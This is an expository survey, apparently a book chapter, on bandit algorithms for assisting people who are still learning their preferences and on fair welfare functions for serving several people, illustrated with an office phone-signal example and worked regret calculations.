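Without the reserved rounds, copying the most frequent request can lead to a permanent mistake. Chan et al. prove this for a greedy person with two arms, one of which has a known mean. Suppose the colleague knows from an earlier job that the soft ring suits them half the time, but has never worked next to a vibrating phone. They ask for vibrating on the first call, and with probability 0.3 it bothers them. Their average for vibrating is now zero, so they ask for the soft ring. The count is tied, and if the assistant breaks ties in favour of the latest request, it rings softly. The colleague learns nothing about vibrating from this, so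 they keep asking for the soft ring, and its lead in the assistant's count grows with every call. Vibrating would have suited them 70% of the time, so expected regret from then on is at least 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 approvals per call. The assistant's record would look much the same if the colleague did prefer the soft ring.

### Why a worse learner can be easier to help

"Win-stay, lose-shift" is a simple rule for yes-or-no rewards: the person asks for the same arm again if it has just succeeded, and otherwise asks for one of the others at random. In the long run, a colleague following this rule alone would get vibrating on only 48% of calls and keep losing about 0.13 approvals per call, because they would switch away from a good signal every time it failed.

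With the right assistant, however, this colleague can do as well as the best possible bandit learner. After the phone vibrates, the colleague asks for vibrating again if they were content and for something else if they were not, so the assistant can work out every reward from the requests. It can then use those rewards in Thompson sampling or any other bandit method, without having to follow the requests. Chan and colleagues prove that in this case some assistant achieves the lowest regret possible in the ordinary bandit problem with these rewards. The person's rule does not need to be sensible, and they could ask for arm 1 whenever they were content and arm 2 whenever they were not, whatever those arms were.

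The assistant has to know which rule the person uses to choose. If a greedy colleague repeats a request for vibrating, the assistant can infer only that vibrating still has the highest average. The colleague may well have disliked it on the last call.

Chan and colleagues also give a lower limit on the information in the person's requests. Suppose there are N arms, each equally likely to be the best, and the assistant picks a wrong one with probability at most f in some round. The requests up to that point must contain at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which arm is best. With 16 arms and a 5% error rate, this is 2.8 bits. The requests can contain that much only if the person has had enough experience with the arms, so an assistant that always uses its current best guess cannot achieve logarithmic regret.

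### Experiments with simulated people

To test these results, Chan and colleagues simulated four-armed bandits over 50 rounds, drawing each arm's success rate at random between 0 and 1. They trained a neural network to assist one type of simulated person at a time and averaged regret over 100,000 runs. Each type followed one of five rules. Three were epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, win-stay-lose-shift and Thompson sampling. The fourth was the upper-credible limit, a noisy rule similar to UCB that researchers use to model human choices. The fifth was the Gittins index, which is optimal when rewards count for slightly less the later they arrive.

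With assistance, the win-stay, lose-shift person had a regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the Gittins index, the best unassisted policy. Assistance raised the person's reward by 3.75, so their regret without it must have been about 7.3. In theory, the assistant could have matched the optimum exactly, and Chan and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to imperfect training.

The table shows how much assistance changed the total reward over 50 rounds, depending on what the assistant's training assumed about the person.

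| Person's actual rule | Correct assumption | Assumed noisily optimal | Assumed epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Upper-credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

An assistant that assumed a learner already knew what they wanted was usually worse than no assistant. A person using epsilon-greedy gained 2.13 from an assistant with the right model but lost 3.95 with one that treated them as noisily optimal. A wrong model of how someone learns can also do harm. The same person lost 2.18 when the assistant assumed they used Thompson sampling. Among the assumptions tested, epsilon-greedy was the safest for the four weaker learners, since it led to assistance that helped all of them. It made people using the Gittins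 index do worse, but that rule leaves little room for improvement.

Ignoring the person's learning also led to false inferences when the assistant only watched. The researchers compared how much probability density each model assigned to the true success rates after five choices. For three of the five learning rules, the model that assumed noisy optimality assigned less density to the true rates than the uniform prior did, so an observer would have been better off ignoring the choices.

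Across variants of the simulated people, regret under assistance tended to be lower when the first five requests contained more information about the best arm (a correlation of −0.82). Simulated people who used less random versions of epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling were easier to assist. Random exploration helps a person who learns alone, but it makes it harder for an assistant to tell whether a choice reflects a preference or an experiment.

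In another version, the assistant decided in each round whether to choose an arm itself or let the person choose, and it learned about the person's preferences only when the person chose. The trained assistant first tried the arms on the person's behalf, then watched what the person chose, then kept to the arm that seemed best. The first phase appeared only when the assistant was trained on the assumption that the person was learning.

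All of these people were simulated, and real people may have habits that none of the rules captures. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated a person who gives losses extra weight and exaggerates small probabilities. Their assistant observed what kind of outcome occurred but not its value. They told it exactly how the person distorted values and probabilities, and it tried to undo the distortion. Over 300 rounds with two arms, this correction raised the average return from 82.0 to 84.1 when the riskier arm was better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). When the safer arm was better, the average return fell from 161.4 to 159.2.

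The correction also assumes that the person's caution is a bias. Koller and colleagues treat it as one because they measure success by average return. But a person who avoids an unpredictable signal may simply dislike unpredictability, and an assistant that "corrected" this would be overriding a real preference.

### Estimating how much a person likes each arm

An assistant that has to weigh one person's wishes against something else needs to know how much they prefer one arm to another, as well as which they like best. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, show that a person's exploration can reveal this. While someone is still learning, how soon they give up on each ring depends on how much worse it is than vibrating, but once they have finished learning and always pick vibrating, their choices don't show how much worse the rings are.

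Suppose the colleague makes 1,000 choices using a version of UCB that gives a signal tried n times a bonus of √(2 ln 1,000 / n). When they switch from the soft ring back to vibrating for the last time, the two signals' scores must be almost equal. Their averages therefore differ by about as much as their bonuses, which an observer can calculate from the counts. If the colleague has used vibrating 800 times and the soft ring 126 times by then, the bonuses are about 0.13 and 0.33, so the estimated gap between the averages is 0.20, which matches the true gap.

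The observer must know the rule to do this calculation. Without knowing the constant in the bonus, they can still estimate the ratios between gaps, for example that the gap between the full ring and vibrating is one and a half times the gap between the soft ring and vibrating. With an explore-first person, the observer can see which arm wins but not by how much, because the number of trials doesn't depend on the gaps.

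Guo and colleagues also prove that no method can generally estimate an arm's mean with an error smaller than order 1/√n if the person tries it n times on average. Their estimators for UCB and for a rule that eliminates arms one by one come within a logarithmic factor of this limit. So the less a person explores, the less an observer can learn about the arms they reject. For example, if a colleague hears the siren ten times and then avoids it, an observer can learn little about how much they hate it. For a learner with logarithmic regret, the error for rejected arms shrinks only about as fast as 1/√(log T).

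These estimates target the true rewards. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, instead try to recover what the learner currently believes. They study learners that choose each arm a with probability

qₐ = v((mₐ − κ)/sₐ).

Here mₐ is the learner's current estimate of the arm's mean, sₐ is their uncertainty about it, v is an increasing function such as the normal distribution function, and κ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is close to Thompson sampling but easier to invert. An observer who knows the learner's initial uncertainty and the noise in the rewards can calculate each sₐ from the number of trials. Applying the inverse of v to the probabilities and subtracting one arm's value from another's removes κ and leaves the difference between the learner's estimates of the two means.

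We can infer how large a gap the learner believes there is between two arms from its choice probabilities, but only while it is undecided. If the arms have uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2 and the learner picks the first with probability 0.80, the believed gap is 0.25, and mistaking that probability for 0.81 would change the inferred gap by only about 0.01. When the learner is nearly certain, a tiny error in the estimated probability causes a large error in the gap, since a probability of 0.99 implies a gap of 0.70 and 0.999 implies 0.93.

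In their simulations, Petriconi and colleagues estimated the probabilities from batches of 500 to 2,000 choices, and the learner did not update its beliefs within a batch. A real person would not make 500 choices without changing their mind, so an observer would need a model of how the probabilities change from one choice to the next.

Knowing someone's beliefs is useful in a different way from knowing their true preferences. If the colleague had one bad experience with vibrating, an assistant that acted on their beliefs would repeat their mistake. But it could notice that the belief rested on a single trial and suggest trying it again. Petriconi and colleagues warn that the recovered gaps may reveal sensitive preferences, which people may not realize they are disclosing through their choices.

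### Bandit agents and real people

In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) tested assistance with 52 people recruited online. Each person played games with six slot machines that gave between 0 and 4 points, with 30 pulls per game. In each round, they made an initial choice, saw an agent's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The agents had more information than the assistant in Chan and colleagues' model because they based their suggestions on the rewards so far, but they had no control over the final choice.

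Everyone played once alone and once with each of four agents. Two agents were epsilon-greedy, with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.9. The third used UCB, and the fourth used a "horizon-aware" UCB, which multiplies the exploration bonus by a factor that falls steadily from 1 at the first pull to 0 at the last. This is another way to decrease exploration over time, and it requires knowing when the game will end.

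People alone had an average regret of 23, the same as UCB alone. Horizon-aware UCB alone had 22, and the two epsilon-greedy agents had 36 and 40. Only horizon-aware UCB improved people's results, and with its help they also did better than the agent did alone. They had about 6 points less regret than people assisted by ordinary UCB, although the two agents differed by only 1 point on their own. People did about as well with the 0.1-greedy agent as with ordinary UCB, even though the 0.1-greedy agent had 13 points more regret on its own.

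People changed their choice to match the suggestion only about 4% of the time, roughly once per game. The suggestions seem to have influenced people more gradually. When playing alone, people took an average of 5.4 pulls to choose a machine that horizon-aware UCB would have suggested, compared with fewer than two when they saw its suggestions. An assistant that measured its usefulness by how often people immediately took its advice would have missed most of its effect.

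The researchers also noticed two styles of play. Twenty-one people tried most of the machines and then settled on one or two, while the other 31 kept exploring at about the same rate throughout. In the first group, 57% got their best score with horizon-aware UCB. In the second, 39% got their best score with the 0.1-greedy agent and only 16% with horizon-aware UCB. Pandya and colleagues suggest that people do better with an agent that explores the way they do. The evidence is weak because they sorted people into groups by hand after seeing the data, and a best score over 30 pulls depends heavily on luck. In the second group, average regret was about the same with both agents.

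In some tasks, the person and the agent each control part of the outcome. *Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams* (Bıyık, Lalitha and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of stacking a burger, where a person adds the patty and cheese and a robot adds the tomato and lettuce. The reward depends on the combination. Each partner sees the other's action but not the reward the other observed. Each also sometimes misses the reward and records a zero.

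If both partners run an ordinary bandit method over all the combinations, their estimates may differ, so each may carry out half of a different plan and they can produce a burger that neither intended. Bıyık and colleagues make the partner who sees rewards more reliably the leader. The leader uses UCB to pick a combination and plays its own half. The follower predicts the leader's next move from recent ones, then uses UCB to pick the best response to that prediction. In the version they analyse, the leader repeats each move once and the follower predicts the leader's previous move, so the prediction is right at least half the time. This is enough for regret of order log T. In their experiments with people, the method improved the team's results, and participants preferred working with it.

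### Learning a shared code in assistance games

When a person's wishes change from one moment to the next, the assistant has to learn what the person's actions mean. An assistance game is a model in which a person and an assistant have the same goal but only the person knows exactly what it is. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for a repeated version of this game. In each round:

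1. The person sees their current preference θ and takes an action.
2. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds with an action of its own.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which depends on θ and both actions. The assistant sees the reward.

For example, a phone's owner might be driving, in a meeting or waiting for an urgent call. They press one of two buttons, which have no meaning at first, and the assistant chooses how to announce calls.

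Instead of the best single arm, the benchmark for regret here is the best pair of fixed rules: a rule π_H that assigns an action to each preference, and a rule π_A that assigns a response to each of those actions. Assistance regret is

α · max Σₜ r(π_H, π_A; θₜ) − Σₜ (reward actually received in round t),

where the maximum is over all pairs of rules, chosen with knowledge of every preference in the sequence. The factor α, between 0 and 1, lowers the standard. With α = 1 the pair must eventually do as well as the best code they could have agreed on.

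The number of possible codes grows quickly. With ten preferences, four actions for the person and five for the assistant, there are 4¹⁰ × 5⁴, or about 655 million, pairs of rules. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid searching them all by using the fact that each extra response available to the person adds less when many others are already available. This property, called submodularity, allows efficient algorithms with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

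No efficient algorithm can do better in general unless P = NP. Suppose the person has k buttons that serve only as signals, and each of the assistant's responses suits some preferences but not others. The best code then uses the k responses that together suit the most preferences. Finding them is the maximum coverage problem, which means choosing k sets that together cover as many elements as possible. It is NP-hard to distinguish cases where k sets can cover every element from cases where they can cover at most slightly more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of them.

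Suppose an efficient learner had sublinear regret for some larger α, with a bound that grew only polynomially with the size of the game. We could turn a coverage problem into an assistance game, let the learner play it with random preferences for a polynomial number of rounds, and check the codes it used. If full coverage were possible, one of those codes would reveal it with at least a fixed probability. If it were not, no code could score high enough to suggest that it was. RP is the class of problems that a fast randomized method can solve with this kind of one-sided error, so such a learner would imply RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

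Under this lower standard, if the best code would earn 0.9 per round, sublinear regret with α = 1 − 1/e guarantees a long-run average of only about 0.57. An algorithm can meet this guarantee and still earn about a third of a point less than the best code in every round, so it need not be consistent in the usual sense. The limit is on computation rather than information, however. A phone with two buttons and three signals has only nine possible response rules, and an algorithm could compare them all.

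The person and the assistant also have to agree on the same code without a central planner. In the first method, the person runs an algorithm that chooses both halves of the code, and acts on their own half. The assistant doesn't see the half chosen for it. It runs a separate bandit algorithm for each of the person's actions, designed to track a best response that occasionally changes. Ignoring logarithms and the number of actions, the person's algorithm changes the code about √T times, and an assistant tracking p changes has regret of about √(pT). With p = √T, the regret is about T^(3/4).

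The second method reduces the rate to T^(1/2), the best possible apart from logarithmic factors, by letting the person announce each change. Before the game starts, both sides agree on a map from sequences of the person's actions to response rules. They also draw a random string of actions to use as an alarm. When the code changes, the person plays the alarm and then the sequence for the new rule. With four actions for the person, five for the assistant and a million rounds, the alarm takes 20 actions and the rule about five more. An alarm of this length has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever occurring by accident.

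During the announcements, the person's actions serve only as signals, so those rounds may earn no reward. In this example, the proof allows for about 62,000 changes, even ignoring its constant factor, and announcing that many would take more than the million rounds available. The guarantee is therefore useful only over longer horizons. It is still unknown whether any method can reach the same rate without an agreement in advance.

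Both methods require the person to run an algorithm and to know what every pair of actions would have earned under their current preference. In Chan and colleagues' setting, the person is finding out what they like, whereas here they already know and are looking for a way to express it. Preferences may vary from round to round, but their sequence must not depend on what the two players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that regret may be linear if this dependence is allowed. For example, it can be at least T/6 when there are three or more preferences and the person has only two actions.

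### Paying people to reveal their preferences

An observer who can change what people receive for their choices can learn more than one who only watches. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who adds payments to people's own utilities and watches how they respond. The principal assumes only that people learn without regret, meaning that, whatever the payments, their total reward over T rounds is at most C√T below that of the best fixed choice, for some constant C.

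Raising the payment for one option until the person switches to it shows how much more they value the other option only if they respond to the current payments alone. In that case, if the colleague switches to the soft ring once it pays 0.2 more than vibrating, they should value vibrating 0.2 more. Learners also respond to past payments, so they may switch late or early. A person whose total payoff so far exceeds that of every fixed choice by K can choose almost anything for the next K rounds and still count as a no-regret learner, so their choices in those rounds may give no information about their preferences.

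Zhang and colleagues' solution is to keep making the popular options less attractive. For a single person, the principal takes these steps:

1. Offer a payment of 1 for every option.
2. Observe how likely the person is to choose each option.
3. Reduce each option's payment in proportion to that probability, then adjust all the payments so that each is between 0 and 2 and their average is still 1.
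4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, then average the payments offered for each option. The less the person likes an option, the higher its average payment.

The person tries to maximize utility plus payment, while the principal tries to minimize it. In such a game, the average strategies of two no-regret learners approach an equilibrium. The only equilibrium payments are those that make every option equally attractive, because otherwise the person would choose the better options and the principal would reduce the payments for those. In the office, these payments are about 0.83 for vibrating, 1.03 for the soft ring and 1.13 for the full ring. The payments for the soft and full rings exceed the payment for vibrating by 0.2 and 0.3, which are exactly the gaps in utility.

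As with comparisons, the principal learns only the differences between utilities, not their overall level. The method needs on the order of (m³ + C²m²)/ε² rounds to learn the relative utilities of m options to within an error of ε. Leaving out constant factors, learning the three signals to within 0.05 would take about 15,000 calls. The colleague would receive about 1 per call, which is as much as the difference between complete disapproval and complete approval.

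With several people, the principal learns one person's utilities at a time, telling the others what to do and paying them enough to comply. The number of rounds this takes is polynomial in the number of combinations of actions, but ten people with three options each already have 59,049. Zhang and colleagues also show how a principal that knows the utilities can use further instructions and payments to steer everyone towards an outcome it prefers. The method therefore serves a principal that wants to change people's behaviour as well as one that wants to help them.

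Payments measure strength of preference in money, whereas ratings and comparisons gave it no unit. But the same sum can mean little to one colleague and a great deal to another, so a less well-off colleague may accept a smaller payment to put up with the full ring even if it bothers them no less.

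## Serving several people who want different things

Everyone near a phone hears the same signal, so when colleagues prefer different signals, regret depends on the rule chosen for combining their rewards. *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hossain, Micha and Shah, 2021) studies a bandit with N people and K arms. Whenever the learner picks arm j, each person i receives a separate random reward between 0 and 1 with mean μᵢⱼ, and the learner sees all N rewards. The learner therefore has N × K means to learn instead of K. Researchers call this a multi-agent bandit, where the agents are the people.

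### The sum, the minimum and the product

Hossain and colleagues give an example with ten people and two arms. Four people get a reward of 1 from the first arm and 0 from the second, and the other six get the reverse. In the office, this could mean that four colleagues want the phone to vibrate and six want the soft ring. If the phone vibrates on a fraction p of calls, each of the four gets an average reward of p and each of the six gets 1 − p.

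A social welfare function turns these ten rewards into one score. The sum is 4p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 2p, which is greatest at p = 0, so the phone never vibrates. The minimum is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is greatest at p = 0.5. The product is p⁴(1 − p)⁶, which is greatest where its logarithm, 4 ln p + 6 ln(1 − p), is greatest. Setting the logarithm's slope, 4/p − 6/(1 − p), to zero gives 4(1 − p) = 6p, so p = 0.4.

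| Objective | Share of calls that vibrate | Each of the four gets | Each of the six gets | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0% | 0 | 1 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Product | 40% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 0.0012 |
| Minimum | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.0010 |

Maximizing the sum gives every call to the majority. Maximizing the minimum splits the calls evenly whatever the sizes of the groups, even with one person against nine. *Bandit Max-Min Fair Allocation* applies the minimum to people's totals over all rounds, so someone who does badly in one round can catch up later. Maximizing the product, known as Nash social welfare, gives each group a share in proportion to its size in this example.

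More generally, maximizing the product ensures that no group can do better by taking its proportional share of the rounds and leaving, as the four colleagues could when the sum of rewards was maximized. At the distribution p that maximizes the product, a small shift towards any other distribution q cannot raise the sum of the logarithms. This implies that the ratios uᵢ(q)/uᵢ(p), where uᵢ is person i's expected reward, add up to at most N. If s of the N people would all be better off controlling s/N of the rounds, using q in them, and getting nothing from the rest, each of their ratios would exceed N/s. These s ratios alone would then add up to more than N, which is impossible.

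Multiplying one person's rewards by a constant does not change which distribution maximizes the product, so a colleague who uses the whole scale does not outweigh one whose scores are all half as large. But the zero point still matters. If the four colleagues politely rated the soft ring 0.5 instead of 0, the product would be greatest at p = 0 and they would never get the signal they want, so they have a reason to exaggerate.

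### Why the learner needs a distribution

Under the sum, a mixture of arms scores the average of what the arms score separately, so it can never beat the best of them. Under the product, either signal used alone scores zero in the example, while the 40/60 mixture does not. The learner has to find a probability for each arm, and Hossain and colleagues measure regret against the best set of probabilities:

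R(T) = Σₜ [max over p of W(p) − W(pₜ)], where W(p) = Πᵢ (Σⱼ pⱼμᵢⱼ).

Here pₜ is the learner's distribution over arms in round t. With one person, the best distribution puts all its probability on the best arm, so the problem is an ordinary bandit. With several people, regret is no longer the sum of each arm's gap times its number of pulls, because the value of pulling one arm more often depends on how often the learner pulls the others.

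### Three algorithms for several people

Hossain and colleagues adapt three familiar methods. Their explore-first learner uses its trials to find the distribution with the highest estimated product, then keeps using it.

Their epsilon-greedy learner takes these steps in round t:

1. With probability εₜ, try the next arm in a fixed rotation.
2. Otherwise, calculate the distribution with the highest estimated product and draw an arm from it.
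3. Observe everyone's reward and update the averages for that arm.

The paper gives two schedules, each with its own guarantee:

εₜ = c · N^(2/3) · K^(1/3) · t^(−1/3) · (log(NKt))^(1/3), or

εₜ = c · N^(1/3) · K^(2/3) · t^(−1/3) · (log(NKt))^(2/3).

Both schedules need a cap at 1, and the theorem does not specify the constant c. The first schedule is the t^(−1/3) schedule for one person, apart from N. If c is 1 and there are ten people and two signals, the phone under the first schedule explores on every call for about the first 2,100 calls, and still explores on more than 60% of calls around call 10,000.

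As with one person, the schedule balances the loss from exploring against the loss from inaccurate averages. By round t, the learner has tried each arm at least about t·εₜ/K times, so each estimated mean is off by at most about √(K log(NKt)/(t·εₜ)), and the error in the product is at most N times as large. Setting this larger error equal to εₜ gives the first schedule, and the total regret is again of order T^(2/3). Epsilon-greedy balances the two losses in every round, whereas an explore-first learner does so once, for a single T. By round t, epsilon-greedy has therefore explored about as much as an explore-first learner with horizon t, so it achieves the same rate without knowing when it will stop.

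The UCB version picks the distribution that maximizes

estimated product + αₜ · Σⱼ pⱼ√(log(NKt)/nⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of times the learner has tried arm j. The weight αₜ is either N or √(12NK log(NKt)), and each choice gives a different bound. UCB improves the rate to √T, but finding the best distribution becomes harder. Maximizing the product alone is easy because its logarithm is concave. The bonus destroys this property, and Hossain and colleagues leave open whether anyone can do the calculation efficiently in general.

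*An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret* (Jones, Nguyễn and Nguyen, 2022) presents an efficient method with a better dependence on N and K. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Regret under the product | Efficient to compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Explore-first | N^(2/3)·K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) or N^(1/3)·K^(2/3)·T^(2/3) | Yes |
| Epsilon-greedy | The same two bounds | Yes |
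| UCB | N·K·√T or √N·K^(3/2)·√T | Unknown |
| Jones and colleagues, first method | √(NKT) + NK | Yes |
| Jones and colleagues, second method | √(KT) + N²K | No |

The √(KT) limit for one person applies here too. If everyone except one person gets a reward of 1 from every arm, the product equals that person's reward, and the problem is an ordinary bandit. Over long horizons, the last method in the table therefore comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible rate. Hossain and colleagues could not prove a log T bound like the one UCB has for a single person.

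### Why the proofs are harder

The product multiplies an error in one person's estimated mean by every other person's reward. Hossain and colleagues bound the resulting error by replacing the true rewards with the estimated ones, one person at a time. Each replacement changes the product by at most the error in that person's reward, because all the other factors are at most 1. The total error is therefore at most the sum of the N separate errors.

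This worst case assumes that all the errors push in the same direction, but people's random rewards are independent, so some errors cancel. McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds how far a function of many independent quantities strays from its average, reduces the factor of N to about √N. This argument works for only one distribution at a time, and there are infinitely many distributions over the arms, so the proof covers them with a fine grid and applies the argument only at the grid points. The number of grid points grows exponentially with K, which is why the second bound for each method has a smaller power of N and a larger power of K.

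An explore-first learner tries each arm a fixed number of times, so its estimates are independent. With epsilon-greedy and UCB, the number of trials is random and depends on earlier rewards. This makes the estimates correlated, so the average of the estimated product may differ from the true product. Hossain and colleagues deal with this by proving the bound for every possible set of trial counts.

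### What changes under the geometric mean

A policy can have small regret under the product and still be very unfair. In the office, the best mixture has a product of only about 0.0012. A phone that always rings softly gives four people nothing, so its product is zero, but its regret after 10,000 calls is only 12. Even without their constants and logarithms, both epsilon-greedy bounds stay above this phone's regret for more than 20 billion calls. With ten people, the guarantee therefore provides almost no assurance that the minority gets its share within any realistic time.

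*No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Vuong and Luo, 2024) uses the geometric mean instead, the Nth root of the product. The same mixture is still best, but its score is now 0.51, on the same scale as each person's reward. If everyone's reward is halved, the geometric mean is also halved, whereas a product of ten rewards is divided by 1,024.

On this scale, learning is much slower. The lowest achievable regret grows as T^((N−1)/N), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on N and K. That is √T for two people, T^(2/3) for three and T^0.9 for ten. With ten people, average regret per round falls as T^(−0.1), so halving it takes 1,024 times as many rounds.

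This is because the geometric mean rises very steeply near zero. Suppose nine colleagues are content with all three signals, while the tenth hates two of them and is suited by the third on only 3 calls in 10,000. If the phone chooses signals at random for 10,000 calls, the tenth colleague will be suited about once, so the phone may never identify the right signal. Choosing at random loses 0.0002 per call under the product, or 2 in total, but 0.046 per call under the geometric mean, or about 460 in total. The proof of the lower bound uses a version of this example.

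Zhang and colleagues' version of UCB achieves the best rate by using a bonus that shrinks when an arm's average reward is close to zero, where the rewards also vary less. With a standard bonus, their analysis would give a worse rate of T^((2N−1)/(2N)), or T^0.95 for ten people.

### When rewards follow no fixed pattern

Those results assume that each person's mean reward from each arm stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues also consider adversarial rewards, which can follow any sequence, and prove that no learner can then guarantee sublinear regret under either the geometric mean or the product.

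The example for the geometric mean uses only two arms and two people, one of whom is always content. The table shows how often the other person likes each combination of signals in two offices.

| | Neither signal | Only the soft ring | Only vibrating | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Office B | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

In both offices, this colleague likes vibrating 40% of the time and the soft ring 50% of the time. The phone hears a reaction to only one signal per call, so no amount of data can tell it which office it is in. But the best share of vibrating calls is 20% in office A and 31% in office B. Any fixed share loses at least 0.0004 per call in one of them. (The paper gives 0.002, which direct calculation does not support, but any positive loss is enough for the proof.)

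The colleague's preferences do not drift in this example. The difficulty arises because this form of regret calculates welfare from each round's actual rewards and then adds up the results, whereas the earlier form used mean rewards. The best mixture therefore depends on how often the colleague likes both signals at once, which the phone never observes. That frequency would not matter if welfare were the sum of the rewards.

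Learning becomes possible again if everyone reports how they would have reacted to every signal, including those the phone did not use. With these reports, Zhang and colleagues achieve regret of order √(KT log T), regardless of the number of people, for any concave welfare function that never falls when someone's reward rises. The drawback is that everyone has to answer K questions per call.

### When people can only compare options

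The product of people's scores is harder to maximize when feedback comes from comparisons. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026) assumes that each person has a Condorcet winner, or favourite. An arm's score for that person is twice the probability that it beats the favourite, so the favourite scores 1.

To find these scores, the learner has to try people's favourite arms, including any that everyone else hates. Each such comparison can reduce the product to zero for one of the two arms compared. Ahmed and Ghasemi prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order T^(2/3)·min(K, N)^(1/3), whereas methods for one person achieve regret of order log T on problems with fixed gaps.

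Their epsilon-greedy method first identifies each person's favourite, then decreases ε as t^(−1/3), up to a logarithmic factor. Its regret grows with T at the same rate as the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. With numerical rewards, regret grows faster under a t^(−1/3) schedule than under UCB, but in this setting no method can achieve a lower power of T.

In simulations with ten people and ten arms, averaged over 30 runs, this method gave the worst-off person 52% more than a learner that maximized the sum, while the average person got only 3% less. A simpler rule, which picks a random person each round and uses their favourite arm, helped the worst-off person about as much but lowered the average by 12%. The simulations used a tenth of the theoretical ε to improve the results, another sign that these schedules explore more than typical problems require.

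### Probing arms before choosing

Jeon and Van Roy's agent could give up some reward to ask about an arm instead of using one. In *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the decision-maker can do both in the same round. It first probes a few arms to see what reward each person would get from them, then gives each person an arm of their own. For example, a taxi dispatcher might check demand in several districts before assigning drivers to them. Probing more arms reduces the round's welfare by a larger fraction, and probing the maximum number reduces it to zero.

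A probe improves the estimate of the mean and also reveals the reward in the current round, so it can be worth doing even when the dispatcher already knows every mean. Choosing the best set of arms to probe is computationally hard, so Xu and colleagues add arms one at a time, each time picking the one that most improves an approximate score. Their learning method has regret of order √(MAT) + MA, ignoring logarithms and a factor from this approximation, where M is the number of people and A the number of arms. This is the same rate as the efficient method of Jones and colleagues.

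In simulations based on New York taxi data, with rewards drawn from six possible values, the probing method's regret after 3,000 rounds was 65% lower than that of a fair method that never probed. The comparison favours probing because regret is measured against the best policy that can probe. If that policy does probe, the regret of a method that never probes grows linearly, even when it knows every mean. The model also leaves out the hardest part of the office problem, since drivers can go to different districts but colleagues in one room all hear the same phone.

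### Rewards with several dimensions

People may also disagree because they give different weights to the same things, such as the price and location of a hotel. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a group of learners that each pick their own arm and receive several rewards at once. Each learner has fixed weights for these rewards, which it shares with its neighbours in a changing network. When a learner receives rewards, it also calculates what they would have been worth to its neighbours, and the learners then average their estimates.

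Wang and Xu's method has regret of order T^(3/4) when measured by the product of everyone's weighted rewards. A second method has Pareto regret of order √T, which measures how far an arm is from the set of arms that no other arm beats on every dimension. Wang and Xu attribute the difference to the fairness requirement. But Pareto regret is also much easier to keep low, since a learner that always picked the cheapest hotel would have none, however much other people cared about location. Wang and Xu also argue that the T^(3/4) rate is unavoidable in their setting, although their theorem proves only an upper bound.

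### Whether to choose one welfare function in advance

Choosing a welfare function in advance gives regret a meaning and also lets the people affected see the rule and object to it before anyone knows who will benefit. One principled reason to choose the product is Kaneko and Nakamura's 1979 result, cited by Ahmed and Ghasemi, that it is the only function satisfying four conditions, including treating everyone alike and favoring any change that benefits everybody.

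The argument against this is that the choice of function can decide the outcome. Kim, Moondra et al. (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, consider generalized p-means, a family of functions whose exponent determines how much weight the worst-off people get. An exponent of 1 gives the average, 0 gives the geometric mean, and minus infinity gives the minimum. In the office example, the best share of vibrating calls is 0% for an exponent of 1, 31% for 0.5, 40% for 0, 45% for −1 and 50% for the minimum. Data about the colleagues' preferences can't show which exponent is right.

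Kim and colleagues propose calculating a small portfolio of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every exponent up to 1. The people responsible can then compare a few policies instead of debating an exponent. In the office, one policy might be enough, since the 40/60 mixture scores at least 80% of the maximum on every function in the family. But if one person disagreed with nine others, the 10/90 mixture that maximizes the product would achieve only a fifth of the best possible minimum, so the choice would matter much more.

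Another approach is to guarantee each person a minimum reward. Manupriya, Himanshu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness*, maximize the sum of rewards on the condition that person i receives at least a fraction Cᵢ of the most they could get from any arm. If every colleague in the office is guaranteed 30%, the phone vibrates on 30% of calls, and the sum is 5.4. Maximizing the product cannot accommodate such guarantees. If two people want opposite arms and are entitled to one third and two thirds of their best reward, maximizing the product gives each of them half, which is less than the second person's two thirds.

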